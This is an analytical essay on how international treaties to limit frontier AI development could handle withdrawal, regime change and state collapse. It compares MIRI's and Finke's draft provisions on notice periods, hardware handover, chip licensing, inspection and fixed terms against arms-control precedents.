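| Grounds for leaving | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardize supreme interests | Extraordinary events | None needed |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None | None |
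| Treatment after leaving | Members may use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop dangerous AI work | Same as any non-member | Same as any non-member |

The Council of Europe's AI convention can allow easy exit because it requires little of its members. They promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but they choose most of the measures themselves and may keep building more powerful systems, so a state would gain very little freedom by leaving. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification in May, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures by September, including those of the United States and Japan.

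MIRI and Finke disagree on notice because they worry about different countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI worries about the state that leaves. During its 12 months' notice, that state would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would have to hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, but MIRI acknowledges that its handover rule goes beyond anything it readily found in earlier treaties.

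Finke worries about a state that never joined the treaty obtaining enough chips to match the signatories. A long notice period would keep a signatory from responding before that state caught up. Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, but the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months, which would have justified a notice period as long as MIRI's.

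Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That precedent is weak because the naval treaty let any party leave from the end of 1936, and Japan did so.

A drafter could guard against both dangers with a long normal notice period and a shorter one that applies only if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the treaty's limits. Neither proposal rules this out, though the parties would then argue about what counts as close.

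### Notice periods and breakout time

A notice period gives the other members extra time only if the departing state keeps complying until the period ends. The table shows how long the other members would have to respond before a departing state finished building what the treaty forbids, assuming that takes six months.

| What the departing state does | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
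|---|---|---|
| Complies until its notice ends | 10 months | 18 months |
| Starts building on the day it gives notice | 6 months | 6 months |
| Starts in secret, and others find out after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

In the second row, a state with a 12-month notice period would finish its forbidden system six months before it could legally start building it. Protection comes from the breakout time and quick detection rather than from the notice period.

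MIRI's handover rule, which requires a departing state to surrender its hardware, is meant to lengthen breakout time. MIRI estimates that a country without AI chips or the industry to make them might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. But the rule relies on the state to comply just after it has decided that its supreme interests are in danger.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that freeze their most advanced AI while their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. At the start of the freeze, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, with 16 times as much computing power, it would need 5.74 months. The gap in ability is the same, but the leading country has less than half as long to respond.

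In Gan's model, a shorter response time means that each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Neither will spend more than it gains from the pause. The agreement stops being sustainable when the response time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Several changes to the assumptions move that date:

| Change to the model | How long cooperation is sustainable |
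|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research, and each can verify the other's | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Still, the AI Futures Project's plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the best case in the table.

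MIRI's treaty would have the same problem, because factories could keep making chips as long as inspectors tracked them. If computing power doubled every six months, then after five years a departing state would have about a thousand times as much to hand over in its 12 months. Drafters could slow this growth by capping the total stock of chips as well as the size of training runs. A cap on chips would cost chip makers and AI companies much more than a limit on training, so it would be harder to negotiate.

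### Fixed terms with renewal

A fixed term shortens the period a government has to forecast before it signs. At the 2% annual exit rate estimated earlier for each of two pivotal parties, a five-year agreement has an 82% chance of lasting its full term.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that when states can't tell in advance who will gain most from a treaty, they agree to a fixed term so that they can see how it works and then renegotiate. In a random sample of treaties, she found that this uncertainty made a fixed term more likely. Governments are very uncertain about who would gain from limits on AI, so her theory suggests that they would prefer a fixed term to MIRI's unlimited one.

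The weakness of fixed terms is that each renewal can fail. Suppose a treaty with five-year terms has a 90% chance of renewal each time. Over 30 years it needs five renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. Multiplying this by the 30% chance that neither party leaves in the meantime gives the treaty about an 18% chance of lasting 30 years.

Drafters can reduce this risk by choosing what happens if the parties do nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty's limits would have continued past its minimum term if no party had given notice. New START ended on a set date because the parties did not replace it. The NPT left its extension to a majority vote of its members, who made it permanent in 1995. A majority vote helps little when two countries matter more than all the others. But a rule that the limits continue until a party gives notice would at least have kept New START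 from lapsing by default.

Finke also argues that lobbyists can concentrate their efforts around a known end date, and that AI companies that expect a limit to expire can spend its last months preparing to race. They could, for example, collect chips and data for a large training run that would begin the day after expiry. To prevent this, the parties might have to restrict preparations too, which would be harder to check than the training itself.

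Elections complicate the choice of date, because every five-year term includes a US presidential election and the outgoing president may be unable to commit the next one. New START survived in 2021 because it was due to expire two weeks after Joe Biden took office, and he wanted to extend it. Setting the deadline at least a year after an inauguration would give a new government time to form a policy.

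### Making exit expensive

A state that left MIRI's treaty would lose most of its AI hardware, and members would normally refuse to sell it more. It could also still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. Members would agree not to retaliate against these actions or treat them as aggression.

Heavy penalties for leaving a treaty have an advantage over forecasts, because they apply to whoever is in power. An elected president, a general who has just seized power and a revolutionary council would all face the same loss of chips, but they would differ in how much they cared. A new regime fighting for survival may not be thinking about its chip supply three years ahead.

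The penalties also have to be believable, and MIRI's precedents involve targets much weaker than the United States or China. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and North Korea kept building weapons. MIRI's examples of force are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China does, and if it left an AI treaty, the United States would have to threaten its data centers.

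Automatic penalties remove the need for governments to agree on a response. The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a participant restore UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, and Iran did not return to the deal's limits.

Between rivals of similar strength, the main disadvantage of leaving a treaty is that the other side will start racing too. In Gan's model, this threat deters cheating. It works only if each country could restart its own program quickly, so both have to keep their chips and researchers ready. But that readiness also makes breakout times short. MIRI's handover rule conflicts with Gan's deterrent because it removes the hardware that the deterrent relies on.

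### Chips in third countries

MIRI suggests that members could put their key AI infrastructure in other countries, though it left this option out of its draft. If a member withdrew, the host country could confiscate or destroy the infrastructure. This would work even if the member's government had collapsed, because nobody in the member country would need to act.

Moving chips abroad is more practical than moving most other strategic assets. People can use an AI system over the internet from another continent, so the country would keep much of the chips' civilian value. But its armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to sending their data to a foreign facility.

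The 2015 Iran deal shows the benefit and the limit of moving material abroad. Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia that December, which helped lengthen its breakout time. But Iran kept thousands of centrifuges, and it built up a new stockpile after the United States left the deal. If a treaty moved a country's chips abroad but left its chip factories in place, the country could also rebuild its stock, though more slowly.

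Assets held abroad don't always restrain their owner either. Russia kept central bank reserves within reach of Western governments and still invaded Ukraine in 2022, after which those governments froze about $300 billion of them. The freeze would make other governments more reluctant to keep chips where foreign governments could seize them.

If the host country could wreck the agreement by returning the chips or keeping them for itself, it would become a third pivotal party. At a 2% exit rate, that would roughly halve the treaty's chance of lasting 30 years. Drafters could reduce this risk by spreading the chips over several hosts, none with enough to train a forbidden system.

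### Shared control over hardware

MIRI also mentions two ways for members to turn off one another's chips. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside each other's clusters, which either side could use to shut the clusters down permanently. Alternatively, manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses.

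Chip licenses that expire automatically are safer than an off switch when a state collapses, because someone has to decide to use the switch, possibly during a crisis and without knowing who controls the data center. If licenses lasted one month, every locked chip in a collapsed state would stop within a month unless the other governments chose to renew its license. The license period would have to be shorter than the breakout time, or a state could finish a forbidden training run before its chips stopped.

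Finke describes a similar arrangement, in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but assumes it won't be available. Without it, a great power's main reason to comply is its reputation.

Allies have shared control of weapons before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a separate key. Ukraine's inheritance of Soviet warheads is a closer case, since Moscow kept the launch codes when the Soviet Union broke up. This made the warheads less useful to Ukraine and probably easier to give up. But no state has yet let a rival control equipment that its economy depended on.

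Such an arrangement would make a state vulnerable to blackmail. In a confrontation over Taiwan, either government could threaten to turn off the other's chips, which might by then run banks and hospitals. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its chips contained tracking and remote shutdown functions, and Nvidia replied that they had no kill switches. A government that sees a possible kill switch as a security threat would need a lot of persuading to install one deliberately.

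The number of governments that must approve a license also matters. If a single refusal could stop every chip, the collapse of one license holder might shut down AI services worldwide. If two approvals out of three were enough, the system would survive the loss of one government, but any two could continue without the third.

Existing chips are a bigger gap. MIRI's licensing idea covers newly made chips, but the millions already in use have no such locks. Members would have to find these and replace or retrofit them. A country could also make its own chips without locks, so the system would still need factory inspectors.

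### Inspection

Inspectors shorten the time a state can cheat unnoticed, though they do not stop it from leaving. MIRI's drafts would bring large clusters into declared sites and let inspectors measure their power use, install cameras and rerun samples of the computations that operators declare. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give members 120 days to register their clusters and require them to update the register every 90 days.

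In the earlier version, a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspicious site. The later version requires consensus in a council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Both governments would keep using satellites and spies, and a refusal would itself be suspicious, but it would not show inspectors what was inside the site.

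Inspection also gets harder as breakout times shrink. To have a 90% chance of finding a secret project before it finishes, inspectors need a 17.5% chance of finding it each month if the project takes 12 months, but 33% if it takes the 5.74 months of Gan's second year. Even then, they might find it too late for anyone to respond.

Inspectors of data centers can miss research that needs few chips. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and it would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. It concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue other approaches to AI unnoticed. A repressive government could also abuse the monitoring of researchers more easily than any other part of the proposal.

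Coe and Vaynman's objection to arms control applies here too, because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this risk. If governments considered it, cooperation might last less than 18.9 months.

Inspection still gives some protection against political upheaval. An inspector who checked a site last week knows how many chips a new regime has inherited, and a register of serial numbers would help track any that disappeared. This advantage lasts only until the new regime expels the inspectors, though an expulsion is a clear warning. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, a few weeks before it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

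### If a signatory breaks up

The earlier MIRI draft has no article on what happens when a party breaks up or loses control of its territory. Its exit terms depend on a government that can give notice and surrender its chips. When the Soviet Union dissolved, five states had to negotiate a new agreement, the Lisbon Protocol, while the weapons stayed where they were.

An AI treaty could settle in advance what happens if a signatory breaks up. It could name the successor that would inherit the old state's seat, require every other successor to join without the right to large clusters, and let inspectors take custody of chips until the successors agreed. It could also set aside money for moving the hardware, so that successors would not have to bargain for funding as Ukraine did.

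Researchers matter as much as hardware, because when a state collapses they may be free to work for anyone. MIRI points to the International Science and Technology Center, which Western governments and Russia established in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. An AI treaty could promise similar jobs, or visas, to a collapsing state's researchers.

Syria is the best precedent for removing dangerous material during a civil war. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American strikes, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried away its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons. But the government had not declared everything, and international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin again in 2017. The removal also relied on Assad's government, which still controlled the storage sites and the road to the port.

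An AI system would be harder to recover than nerve gas, because its new owners could copy it before handing it over. Custody rules would therefore work best under a treaty that had prevented anyone from building the most dangerous systems. Collapse is also the least likely political failure that drafters have to plan for. The rules are worth including mainly because they impose almost no burden until someone needs them.

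### The features compared

The ratings in the next table are judgments based on the evidence above. They assume the parties have already agreed to each feature, which is a large assumption for some features.

| Feature | Election | Regime change | State collapse | Secret violation | Breakdown between the main powers | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal | Helps a little | Helps a little | No help | No help | Could hurt | Yes |
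| Long notice | Helps | Helps a little | No help | No help | No help | Yes |
| Costly exit | Helps | Helps a little | No help | Helps a little | Helps a little | Partly |
| Chips in third countries | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Depends on the hosts | Partly |
| Shared control over hardware | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps, or makes the crisis worse | No |
| Inspection | No help | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps | Ends when inspectors leave | Partly |
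| Custody rules | No help | No help | Helps | No help | No help | Yes |

Long notice periods for withdrawal help most where elections can change who governs, because a new government can cancel an exit before it takes effect, as Gambia's did with the ICC, or reverse it soon afterward, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement. They do less to restrain a new dictator, who does not have to worry about the next election.

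Hardware in third countries and shared controls are the only features that help against both regime change and state collapse without relying on the new rulers. They only work on chips that the other members know about, so they do less against a secret program. Inspection does more against a secret program but relies on the new rulers, so a treaty would need it alongside any hardware controls.

No treaty feature would reliably withstand a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. If the two governments became enemies, they could expel each other's inspectors and ignore the penalties. Shared controls would still work until one side found a way around them, but they might give each side a reason to strike first.

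The features that protect best against regime change are the least ready to use. Lawyers could write a fixed term, a notice period or a custody rule into a treaty today. Members could also count chips, put inspectors in data centers and destroy hardware with existing methods. Moving chips abroad needs no new technology either, but host countries would need enough buildings and electricity.

Remote control is less advanced. MIRI wrote in 2025 that tools for remotely checking what a chip is doing were in their early stages, that owners could avoid them by not updating a chip's software, and that inspectors would at first need physical access. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report on plans for an invasion of Taiwan, the companies that build and run the most advanced chip-making machines can disable them remotely. But a company turning off its own product is much simpler than two hostile governments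 trusting a lock that neither can secretly open, and no rivals have tested such a lock on each other's chips.

Choosing among these features doesn't entirely remove the need for forecasting. Under the earlier MIRI draft, officials would approve transfers of chip-making equipment only after assessing the risk that the receiving member would withdraw. Such equipment lasts for many years, so they would have to make long-range forecasts, which have the weakest record. A safer rule would assume that any buyer might withdraw and require the same controls on all the equipment.

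### Do strict exit terms keep states from joining?

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that they can't easily leave. Helfer argues that exit clauses work like insurance, because states will accept deeper commitments if they can leave when things go badly. Finke adds that a state that feels trapped may break the agreement instead of leaving, and thinks this would be easy if other states couldn't turn off its chips. A strict exit rule could then replace open withdrawals with secret violations, which are more dangerous.

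The history of the NPT supports the first point. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed that the treaty last indefinitely. Koremenos describes how non-nuclear states such as Italy and West Germany resisted, since they were giving up nuclear weapons without knowing how the bargain would turn out. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years. By 1995 members had seen how the treaty worked and made it permanent.

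Trade agreements provide good statistical evidence that flexibility attracts members. The political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found in 2008 that countries whose laws let them use the World Trade Organization's anti-dumping exception were more likely to join the organization and agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs. The exception lets a country raise tariffs temporarily against unfairly cheap imports while remaining a member. However, a few months of unrestricted AI development might not be as easy to reverse as a temporary tariff.

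The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has one of the strictest exit clauses. Members must give 12 months' notice, and a member at war stays bound until the war ends. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The exit clause is probably not what keeps the nuclear powers out, since they reject the ban itself. But the treaty does show that states accept strict exit terms most readily when the treaty bans something they don't have.

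Of the three AI texts, the Council of Europe's convention is the easiest to leave, and the United States has signed it. But it also requires the least, so its signatures don't show whether the easy exit or the light obligations attracted countries. An easy exit does not make up for doubts about whether a rival is cheating. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests.

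The deterrent effect would therefore be largest for the United States and China, which have the most hardware to lose and are the members an AI treaty would need most. Drafters could start with a fixed term and modest exit costs, as the NPT's negotiators did, and add hardware controls at each renewal as members gained confidence. MIRI's staged plan begins with information-sharing and tests of verification methods before any ban. But the NPT's trial period lasted 25 years, while in Gan's example the time for a safe response runs out in less than two.
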